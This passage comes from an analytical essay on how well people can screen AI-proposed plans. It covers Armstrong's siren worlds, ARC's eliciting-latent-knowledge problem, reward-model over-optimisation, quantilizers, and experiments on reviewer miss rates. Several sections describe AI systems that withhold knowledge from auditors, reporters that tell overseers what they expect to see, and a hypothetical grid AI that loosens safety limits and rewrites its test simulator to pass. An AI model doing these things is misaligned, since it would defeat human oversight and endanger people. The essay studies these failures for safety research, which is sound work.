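She could also play the move and see what happens. If she does this for a hundred games, she will have a good idea of whether to trust the program, even if she never understands its moves. This works because games are short, losing does little harm, and each game is much like the last.

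In the second example, the system gives her a DNA sequence, along with a claim that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. She could read the sequence in a few minutes, since a protein of 300 building blocks needs only 900 letters of DNA. But a protein's effects depend on the shape it folds into, and Yudkowsky pointed out that people couldn't confirm for themselves that this sequence would fold as claimed. To check it, she would need knowledge she doesn't have, as well as the extra time that would help, at least in principle, with the chess move.

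Part of this example is dated, because AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, has made it much easier to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. A reviewer could now check that part of the claim, but she still wouldn't know what the protein does in a living patient. Medicine usually deals with this by testing on cells, then animals, then a few volunteers, which would catch many bad cures. Testing gives less protection if the danger begins as soon as a laboratory makes the substance, as it might with the microscopic machines that Yudkowsky described to Ngo.

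### Judging a summary

In the chess example, the program could summarise the tree so that nobody has to read all of it. Karnofsky's definition of a tool included a user-friendly summary, but in *Tools versus agents* Armstrong argued that the summary was nearly the whole problem. Someone who relied on a summary to approve a long technical plan could judge the plan no better than the summary described it.

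The AI then needs some standard for a good summary. If the standard is that people will later agree the summary was good, the AI can meet it by changing what they think. If programmers write an objective standard instead, the summaries may omit whatever the programmers forgot to mention, just as a plan sacrifices whatever its stated goal leaves out.

Armstrong argued that people can't find the most accurate summary of a plan by comparing several. They can tell which is clearest, but to judge accuracy they would have to know the plan itself, and then they wouldn't need a summary. People could train the AI on small plans they understand, but he saw no guarantee that it would then describe very large ones accurately.

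He thought the best they could do was spot-checks. How well spot-checks work depends on how common the errors are. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and the reviewer checks 20 of them, chosen at random, against the summary. If the summary misdescribes 50 steps, she has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. A single misdescribed step may be enough to make the plan unsafe, and her chance of finding it is 2%.

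A commenter objected that Armstrong had assumed an AI whose reasoning nobody could follow. Many programs of the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read, and designers could use simpler AIs to monitor more complicated ones. Another commenter replied that most learning methods then in use were already fairly opaque. Today's leading systems are even more opaque.

### The diamond in the vault

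In December 2021 Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on a similar problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery, where a camera films the diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the footage so far to forecast what the camera will show if the vault carries out a possible sequence of actions.

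People can follow some of the action sequences, but many are far too complicated. They can still screen a plan by looking at the predicted picture, instead of a summary, and saying whether they like it. The designers train a second model to imitate these judgements, then search for action sequences whose predicted pictures would get a high rating.

Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others lose it but leave the camera showing the same scene. A person who sees only the picture will rate both equally highly. Yet the predictor may well have computed what happens to the diamond in order to forecast the picture. "Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of getting that information out of the predictor.

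An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language. The reporter might learn to be what ARC calls a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has worked out, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the picture.

| What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
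|---|---|---|---|
| It stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| It goes, but the picture stays the same | A diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the second row, where the trainers don't know the right answer. In the cases the trainers can grade, the reporters agree, so both get full marks. ARC wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it didn't know how to obtain direct translation, and feared that a simple search for a reporter would produce the human simulator. It also doubted that giving the trainers more time or AI assistance would be enough.

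Half a year after publishing this, Christiano told Yudkowsky that checking is much easier than making. But he explained in his reply that his research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong, and that easy checking wasn't part of his central plan. So he accepts that plans like those in the vault are possible, but disagrees with Yudkowsky about how soon people would have to rely on them. He expects AI to be very useful, including for safety research, before it is catastrophically dangerous.

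ARC has since offered prizes for proposals to solve this problem. One family of proposals, described in *ELK prize results*, would have trainers favour reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator answers yes whenever the picture looks right. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that picks at random among the situations that fit the picture. Its answers would vary, so it would score well without reporting any of the predictor's information.

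According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Burns and colleagues found in 2022 that certain patterns in a language model's internal numbers track whether a statement is true. They found these patterns without labelling any statements as true or false. This suggests that models often contain knowledge that their answers don't show. But researchers can only confirm that a pattern tracks the truth by testing it on questions they can answer, and it may not do so on questions they can't.

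In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a particular piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it, and then measured how well various techniques helped an auditor guess it. The best techniques worked without access to the models' internals. That is encouraging, although the auditors were looking for one simple fact that the researchers had planted.

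Two papers from 2026 take widely different positions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* stresses that developers can't directly correct answers about things they can't observe, so the training objective can't depend directly on those things. What people can observe does change, however. The paper gives the example of Neptune, which astronomers had only inferred until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to get around the limit on what developers can correct by training a model under judges of varying quality, telling it how good each judge is, and later asking it to answer as if for an ideal judge. Since no ideal judge takes part in the training, this relies on the model extending the pattern correctly.

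In October 2026, researchers were still developing models to test methods for drawing out knowledge that an AI withholds. Finke and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, judged the existing test models inadequate and trained new ones that know more about software flaws than their overseer does and withhold that knowledge. Their strongest model was much better than earlier ones at resisting attempts to draw the knowledge out, which makes it a better test for future methods.

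### Three classes of plan

Much of the dispute comes from people having different kinds of plans in mind. Some plans come with an easy, decisive test, like the 60-kilometre delivery round or a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The comparison with NP holds for these plans, which are the cases Wentworth said it covers. The planner's skill and goals don't matter as long as the test covers everything the reviewer cares about. But the bakery owner could add up the distances correctly and still not know that one of the bridges is too weak for her van.

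Other plans have no single test, but a reviewer can check their steps one by one. Suppose a company plans to move its payroll to new software by copying the employee records, comparing the totals, running the old and new systems side by side for two months, and then switching. An accountant can judge each step, ask for an explanation of any she doesn't follow, and recognise a mistake when a colleague points it out.

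Christiano's and Leike's claims fit this plan well. Yudkowsky's remark that a superior planner can't produce a fully understandable plan matters little here, because the company wants to save labour and doesn't need a discovery. Wentworth's warning still partly applies, because the accountant has to know what is missing from the plan as well as what is in it, and listing everything a payroll system must do could take as much work as moving the system.

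Plans are hardest to check when their safety depends on long-term effects. Around 1930 manufacturers began filling refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which did not burn or poison people, unlike several of the gases they replaced. A reviewer at the time could have read every step of the plan and repeated every laboratory test, and she would have been right to prefer the new gases given what she knew. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases rise high into the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

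Here Yudkowsky's claim holds, because reading the plan could not have revealed its consequences. Wentworth's does too, since nobody knew to look at the ozone layer. Christiano was right that people can confirm a fault once someone points it out, and other scientists did confirm this one, but by then the gases had been in use for more than forty years. Many power-seeking steps also belong in this class. Giving the bakery assistant standing access to the bank account does no harm on the day the owner approves it, and whether it does harm later depends on how the assistant uses the account.

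## What happens when plans are selected from a very large number?

A reviewer always sees a plan that has been selected, not drawn at random, from a very large number of possible plans. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options for each, there are 10^20 possible plans. If all eight billion people on Earth each read one plan per second without stopping, they would need about 400 years to read them all.

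When there are very many possible plans, nobody reads them all, and a system picks the few that people see. Selection pressure is the degree to which a plan was chosen from many candidates because it scored well on some measure. A plan that a colleague jots down has been under very little selection pressure, while the highest-scoring plan out of 10^20 has been under a great deal.

### What the reviewer gets to choose from

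In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong's list of ways to prevent human suffering is long partly because it includes many versions of each bad idea. It has separate entries for killing everyone with plagues, with nuclear weapons and with tiny robots.

Harmful plans can outnumber good ones because fewer of their steps have to be right. As an invented example, suppose each plan has 20 steps with 10 options per step. A harmful plan that reaches its goal whatever anyone chooses in 12 of the steps has 10^12 versions. A good plan that leaves only 8 steps open, because the others have to be right for nobody to get hurt, has 10^8 versions. If the system shows the reviewer one of these versions at random, she will see a good one about once in 10,000 times.

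There are also many versions of good plans, and for many requests they will be the majority. But a good plan has to reach the goal without harming anything else people care about, and each extra condition rules out some versions.

The effect on screening follows from three numbers. Let p be the base rate, m the reviewer's miss rate and s the share of safe plans that she approves. Of all the plans she reads, a share pm is unsafe and gets approved, and a share (1 − p)s is safe and gets approved. The share of unsafe plans among the approved ones is therefore

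pm / (pm + (1 − p)s).

Take a reviewer who misses 20% of unsafe plans and approves 90% of safe ones.

| Unsafe plans among those she reads | Unsafe plans among those she approves |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 99% | 96% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. Her review divides the odds that a plan is unsafe by s/m, or 4.5, whatever the starting odds. At starting odds of 1 to 99, that is a useful extra safeguard. At 99 to 1, it lowers the odds only to 22 to 1, which makes little practical difference. To get the unsafe share of approved plans down to 1% in the last row, she would have to miss no more than about 1 in 11,000 unsafe plans.

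So the same reviewer can be a good safeguard or a useless one, depending on what generates the plans. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes her miss rate stays the same however hard the system searches.

### Selecting the reviewer's mistakes

Suppose each plan has a true value, and a reviewer's score for it is that value plus an error. Suppose also that the value and the error are independent and each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so she is as likely to overrate a bad plan as a good one. Her expected error is zero if the system shows her one plan at random, but positive if it goes ahead with the plan she scores highest, because overrated plans are more likely to get the highest score.

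| Candidates | Expected score of the top plan | Part that is true value | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Auction winners often have the same problem, since the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. The reviewer doesn't have to read all 1,000 plans for this to happen. A program that has learned to predict her scores can rank the plans for her, and it will then select for her errors as well as its own.

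The split is even because the true values and the reviewer's errors have equal spreads. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the real share of a score's lead over the average is Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), where X is the true value and Z the error. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 and the true values a standard deviation of 1, only a fifth of the top plan's lead would be real.

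The top plan is worse than it looks, but it is still much better than a random plan, and adding candidates still improves it. If errors always behaved like this, the only drawback of a large search would be that the chosen plan was somewhat worse than expected.

A reviewer's errors have heavy tails if very large errors happen much more often than a normal curve allows. Suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 hits a blind spot, and the reviewer overrates it by 10 standard deviations. The chance that the candidates include such a plan is 1% with 10 candidates, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 10,000. If they do include one, the reviewer will almost always choose it, because the best ordinary plan scores only about 5 on the same scale. Since the blind spot caused its high score, the chosen plan is unlikely to be much better than one picked at random when there are 1,000 candidates.

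Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the plan with the highest score is chosen. If true values follow a normal curve and errors follow a power law, which makes extreme errors much more common, the expected true value of the chosen plan falls back toward the average as the number of candidates grows. With enough candidates, choosing the top-scoring plan is almost no better than choosing at random. It can be worse than random if the plans the reviewer can't assess properly are worse than average, which is quite plausible when the reviewer can't see the damage they would do.

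### Siren worlds

In 2014, Armstrong described an extreme case in a thought experiment about a malicious superintelligent AI, confined so well that it can only propose future worlds for people to inspect. If they approve one, it comes about exactly as proposed. The AI must be honest throughout, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to propose.

The inspectors judge a world by their values, the questions they think to ask and the tests they can devise. These are all much simpler than an entire future, so there could easily be a world that passes every test but is horrible in ways they didn't check. Armstrong called this a siren world.

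He then removed the AI from the scenario. If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds for the one that looks best on inspection can find them even if nobody intends to deceive.

Bad worlds that look good should be rarer than good worlds, because they need a lot of machinery to keep up appearances. Armstrong took this argument seriously, but he thought there was another danger, which he called marketing worlds. A marketing world conceals no deliberate evil, but it ranks first because everything in it serves to impress the inspectors. A really good world would lose to it, because people in a good world don't go around announcing how happy they are in case somebody is checking.

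Hiring has a milder version of this problem. A firm that interviews five people and hires the one who interviews best will probably get a decent employee. If it could interview everyone on Earth, it would get someone extremely good at interviews, but not necessarily good at the job.

Armstrong didn't think more layers of checking would solve the problem. He argued that if plans go through a summary, an automatic test, and then a human inspector, the search will find whatever does best at all three. He seems to me too certain that this holds for every possible test, since each layer also removes some bad worlds, and a good enough set of tests would remove nearly all of them. His argument gives a reason to distrust the winner of a very large search, but no estimate of how often the winner is bad.

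The risk comes from choosing the top-rated option, not from the size of the search by itself. If 1 in 1,000 acceptable-looking worlds is secretly bad, a world picked at random has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad whether the sample contains a thousand worlds or a trillion. Armstrong expected that picking at random among worlds that people would call "pretty cool" would probably turn out well.

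### Asking again after each rejection

A reviewer who rejects a plan will usually ask for another one. If the system offers only unsafe plans, each request is another chance for her to approve one by mistake. Suppose she misses 5% of unsafe plans and her errors are independent. The chance that she approves at least one of 50 plans is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, and it passes 50% at the 14th plan.

In practice, a reviewer's errors on different plans aren't independent. If the system keeps offering versions of one plan whose flaw she has recognised, she may reject all 50. But if she explains what she disliked each time, the system may remove only the part she noticed from the next plan.

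A run of rejections is evidence about the system, so she could decide to stop and report a fault after three in a row. An unsafe plan then gets through only 14% of the time. If she rejects 10% of safe plans, a system that offers only safe ones would lead her to report a fault by mistake only once in 1,000 requests. The rule has almost no downside, except that she has to go without a plan when she stops, which people with a deadline may find hard.

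### Measured over-optimisation

Researchers have measured what happens when a system selects strongly for high scores on a learned proxy for human approval. The proxy is usually a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Over-optimisation means selecting so strongly for high scores that the real quality of the answers falls.

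Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of human judges. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on most of those comparisons to predict its judgements. A language model then generated n answers to a question, and the large model scored the answer that a small model had rated highest. As n grew, the large model's score for the selected answer rose at first and then fell, even though the small model's score kept rising.

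The grades fitted a simple formula:

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

R is the gain over an unselected answer, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

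The distance grows very slowly with the number of answers. It is 1.2 for the best of 10 answers, 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. For the best of 10^20 it would be 6.7, about twice the largest distance tested in this experiment. The formula may not hold at that distance.

Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in grades, because with such errors more selection always helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the small reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model will keep giving longer answers higher grades well after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models and more data both reduced the problem. A larger language model didn't make it worse, but the researchers noted that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose and advised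 caution in extrapolating.

Some later training methods learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't remove the problem of over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a similar formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

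The most recent measurements concern how much human judgement is needed to make stronger selection safe. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. It then measured the largest gain each small model could achieve before stronger selection stopped helping, using 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. This peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

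The square root of the logarithm grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%, and doubling its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results nearly as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth in proportion to the amount of data, or to its square root, fitted badly. The pattern also held, though less tightly, when about a third of the comparisons were wrong.

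Aouad and colleagues conclude from their theory that developers should increase selection pressure no faster than the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, and no slower. Weaker selection wastes some of the data, while stronger selection risks favouring the reward model's mistakes. They also say that research from 2023 to 2025 found ways to reduce the damage, such as combining several reward models or marking down uncertain answers.

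All three studies use an AI in place of the human, so they measure how far one program's judgement drifts from another's. Screening depends instead on the gap between what people approve and what is good for them. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The studies also measure average quality, and a rambling answer is very different from an unsafe plan. They do show that approval can stop being a good guide at numbers of candidates that any laboratory can afford to generate.

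### How much people would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue mathematically that strong enough selection has much worse results than rambling answers. They consider an AI that knows its environment well and picks the course of action that leads to the best outcome according to a fixed measure, which can be a formula or something learned from people's choices.

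In one example, an AI maintains the software of an electricity grid and gets credit for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the AI loosens the limits and rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. The danger comes from the AI's competence, since an AI that made random changes would hardly ever get one accepted.

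Anyone who knows about this fault can fix it, but the theorem is about how much information people would have to supply to exclude all such faults in advance. Roughly, that amount is at least the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the AI needs on its list in case the others prove unattainable. For the coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes. A reviewer's yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so supplying a single terabyte would take at least eight trillion verdicts.

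The weak point is the assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's values for different outcomes are related, so a reviewer who rejects one way of killing everyone has told the system a good deal about the rest of Armstrong's list. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and argue that the amount of information stays enormous if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But they still assume that the value of one group reveals nothing about the value of another, so the result is best read as a warning about what could happen, and the real numbers are unknown.

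They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under fairly mild conditions, pursuing even a measure that contains very little information can be better than doing nothing, provided the AI doesn't pursue it too hard.

### Do current systems search this hard?

Today's language models write a plan a few letters at a time rather than ranking 10^20 plans. They choose each piece according to probabilities learned largely from text that people wrote. A user who asks for a plan typically gets one draft, or perhaps the best of a handful.

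If 1 draft in a million is unsafe, the chance that the best of 10 drafts is unsafe is at most 10 in a million, because the best draft can be unsafe only if at least one of the 10 is. This limit holds even if the ranking always puts an unsafe draft first.

A handful of plans may also be enough. If plan quality is normally distributed and someone ranks the plans perfectly, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 therefore roughly doubles the benefit, but in the blind-spot example it also raises the chance of including a badly overrated plan from 1% to 63%. For most everyday requests, the benefit is not nearly worth the added risk.

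Armstrong also suggested limiting the number of futures by searching only over decisions that people actually face. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give about 33 million futures. He thought so few futures were unlikely to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions was to switch on an AI that was trying to impress the inspectors.

These replies are weaker for the plans that worried Yudkowsky, which are very rare. If only one plan in a trillion would solve the problem, 10 drafts almost certainly won't contain it.

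The ceiling also depends on drafts being safe to begin with. Training is itself a form of selection, so a single draft from a trained model may already reflect a lot of selection pressure. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop this training early and then freeze the model, so it is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. They leave open whether it behaves as if it were.

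### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a method that deliberately limits how strongly it selects for high scores. The method, called a quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top few percent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

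Picking at random from the top 1% of actions in a trusted distribution makes each of those actions at most 100 times as likely as before and rules out the rest. The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times what it would be if the system drew from the whole distribution, or 10 times for the top 10%. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, which is a big advantage over trying to write a complete goal.

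A quantilizer also limits how often the reviewer's blind spots let an unsafe plan through. Suppose that 1 human plan in a million is unsafe and that she would miss a fifth of those. Then 1 human plan in 5 million is both unsafe and missed. If the quantilizer picks at random from the top 1% of human plans, such plans can make up at most 1 in 50,000 of those it shows her, even if the ranking favours exactly the ones she misses.

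*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* makes a related case for a robot whose reward readings are wrong in some places.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives the example of a shower that inflates a robot's reward readings. A robot that heads for the highest reading ends up in the shower. A robot that picks at random among all the places with high readings will probably do well, if many more of those places are actually good than only appear good.

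A quantilizer's safety depends on its trusted distribution. If it drew evenly from all 10^20 plans, the top 1% would still contain 10^18 of them, and most of those might be variants of a disastrous plan. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from. The usual answer is human behaviour. The intuition, given in *when to use quantilization*, is that people setting a goal may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

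Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when the same choice comes up repeatedly. If the chance of a missed unsafe plan is 1 in 50,000 per plan, the chance of at least one in 10,000 plans is up to 18%. Nobody has settled how to build a quantilizer either, and a reply in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, calls training one an open problem.

People may also be tempted to narrow the top few percent. *Embedded Agency* compares the percentage to a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Good results at 10% make 1% look reasonable, and then 0.1%. Someone who wants a plan that people would write only once in a trillion tries has to set the percentage to one in a trillion. The guarantee then allows a trillion times the harm of an ordinary human plan, so it is too weak to be useful.

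## How often do people miss faults in plans and texts they check?

The 20% miss rate for unsafe plans in the earlier examples was only an illustration. The closest real numbers come from experiments in which researchers insert faults into a text and count how many each reader finds. Medical journals were running such experiments in the 1990s, so we have data on what careful people miss even when no AI is involved.

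### What experts miss without AI

Journals usually ask peer reviewers, researchers in the same field, to check a paper for errors before publishing it. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Those who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Neither knowing who had written the paper nor having to sign their reports made a difference.

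A larger experiment at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. They sent the reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors added. On the first paper, before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors, missing 71% of the nine. On the next two papers, they found an average of 2.71 and 3.0.

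*Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of scientific publishing, calls this experiment alarming. It is less alarming for screening papers with many errors, because a reviewer needs only one good reason to reject a paper. If she finds each major error 29% of the time, independently of the others, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the nine. If a paper has only one major error, her chance of finding it is 29%. An unsafe plan may well resemble a paper with one major error, with a single harmful step among twenty.

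Adding reviewers should help, though probably less than if each missed faults independently, because reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Twenty independent reviewers who each missed 71% of faults would together miss only about 0.1%. The *BMJ* reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, where patients aren't allocated to treatments truly at random. They were much less likely to notice errors about the context of a study. If 20 reviewers all check the method and skip the context, they won't catch many more faults than one would.

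People also don't always act on the faults they notice. Of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper, over 60% had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the others. Those who noticed it but didn't recommend rejection may have thought the researchers could explain or fix it.

Training reviewers made little difference at the *BMJ*. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. It also found that emailing reviewers a reminder to use a reporting checklist probably has little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods.

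A tool that takes reviewers through specific questions may help them judge a text more accurately. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial report each assessed one. They used an online tool based on a standard list of what such reports should contain. On average, they correctly judged whether the reporting was adequate on 6.39 of nine points. The journals' usual review process averaged 5.03 on the same papers, and random guessing would average 4.5.

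The juniors had a narrower job than ordinary reviewers, since they had to decide whether the report contained particular items, not whether the study was good. But an omitted precaution is hard to see in a plan, and the juniors spotted omissions fairly well once they had a list.

Software developers do similar work when they review code for security flaws. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known exploitable flaws, three of which the researchers had added. No developer found all seven, and on average they found a little over two. More experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that weren't there, so part of their apparent skill was a greater readiness to report flaws.

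Developers who miss a common type of flaw can often find it after someone warns them it is there, although many still can't. This partly supports Christiano's view that people can recognise a fault once someone points it out.

Unlike the studies of these papers and programs, research on lying covers cases where someone is trying to fool the person checking. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports in which over 24,000 people, without training or equipment, tried to tell whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements. If a lie is like an unsafe plan, that is a miss rate of 53% and a false alarm rate of 39%.

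Most of these judges watched or listened to strangers and had no way to check what they heard. A reviewer with a written plan can look things up and take her time, so she may do much better. But she should not expect to do better if she can only judge whether the plan seems honest.

### Trust in plausible plans

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied it using plans much like those people approve in today's products. The researchers gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking a flight, and an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had faults.

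One of the four groups of participants could edit the plan before the assistant started, another could correct each action as the assistant went along, a third could do both and the last could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. He and colleagues counted an answer as right if the person trusted a plan that scored 5 out of 5 for quality, or distrusted one that scored less.

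| What people could change | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Right about the plan | Correct final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 51% | 54% |
| Actions only | 3.8 | 50% | 53% |
| Plan only | 3.6 | 50% | 47% |
| Plan and actions | 3.7 | 50% | 56% |

All four groups judged about half of the plans correctly, which is no better than chance. Editing a plan did not make people better at judging it, and on average the edits made the plans slightly worse.

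The results for individual tasks are more informative. The table below covers only the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, because they all judged the same ones. The ranges are for the two groups, and the last column shows how often the assistant succeeded when nobody could change anything.

| Task | Plan quality | People who trusted the plan | Correct final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 80–89% | 0% |
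| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | 5 | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | 5 | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people trusted faulty plans and sound plans equally often, 87% of the time. If trusting a plan counts as approving it, they missed 87% of the faulty plans and wrongly rejected 13% of the sound ones. When a reviewer approves safe and unsafe plans equally often, an approved plan is as likely to be unsafe as one nobody reviewed. Across all four groups, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was 0.06, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

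It is a bit surprising that participants weren't more suspicious, since the faulty plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. But participants earned about £8 an hour, plus five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, which gave them little incentive to study a plan for a simulated credit card payment.

The quality scores also don't measure exactly how much harm a plan would do. The credit card plan lost marks but worked 78% of the time, so people weren't foolish to trust it. Over the whole experiment, plans that scored 3 or 4 led to a correct result 59% of the time, compared with 67% for plans that scored 5. Only plans that scored 1 or 2 almost always failed, leading to a correct result 1.8% of the time.

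The currency plan is the clearest case of overreliance. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always skipped one of them. The tutorial had explained this rule, but at least 80% of people in each group trusted the plan.

The plan needed only one step split in two, and people who could edit had a button for this. Yet its average score rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 in one editing group and 2.4 in the other, and between 10% and 13% of those people ended up with the right transactions. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Across all six tasks, they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Their changes lowered the average score of each of the three sound plans. The alarm plan's score, for example, fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in the group that could edit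 only the plan.

The trip to Japan went wrong in another way. The plan rightly told the assistant to choose an itinerary, but the assistant usually chose one that didn't match the request. Nobody could have found that mistake by reading the plan, because the assistant made it only when carrying out the plan. Letting people correct the actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so most of them missed the mistake even when they could see it. A reviewer who approves a plan also approves any choices it leaves to the assistant, and here that choice caused nearly all the failures.

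People who knew more about automatic assistants trusted this one more and were slightly worse at telling whether its final results were correct.

GPT-3.5 is far behind current models. A better model would avoid many of these faults, but the remaining ones might be harder to see, so we can't infer today's miss rate from the experiment. The experiment does show that people may approve a plan because it reads well, even when they have a tool to edit it.

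### Prompts that make people stop and think

Doctors and pilots sometimes use checklists or compulsory pauses to stop themselves acting on a first impression. Designers have tried the same idea with AI users, who must answer short questions before going on. These reflection prompts are technically called "cognitive forcing functions".

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts on AI plans for writing tasks. Each of their 214 participants worked through five tasks, such as analysing customer reviews of an app or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw a plan and a draft based on it. Two of the plans had no planted error, one had an incorrect step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so any error in the plan was also in the draft.

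The first prompt asked people to choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed when proposing it. The second asked them to pick the most critical step and imagine what would happen if it failed or changed. Some participants got the assumptions prompt, some got the what-if prompt, some got both, and the rest saw only a button marked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether each participant had correctly identified the planted error or, if there was none, had said so.

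In the unadjusted results, the assumptions group was the most accurate and over-relied on the AI least often. Its lead was statistically significant only over the what-if group, not over the people who just clicked "Proceed". The researchers then ran a second analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and between people, such as how open-minded they were.

| Group | Rank by direct count | Accuracy after adjustment |
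|---|---|---|
| Assumptions prompt | 1st | 33% |
| Both prompts | 2nd | 42% |
| No prompt | 3rd | 52% |
| What-if prompt | 4th | 58% |

Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, but the ranking of the groups from best to worst in one is exactly reversed in the other. The results for the tasks also conflict. People were less accurate on tasks with planted errors in the direct count, but more accurate on them in the adjusted analysis.

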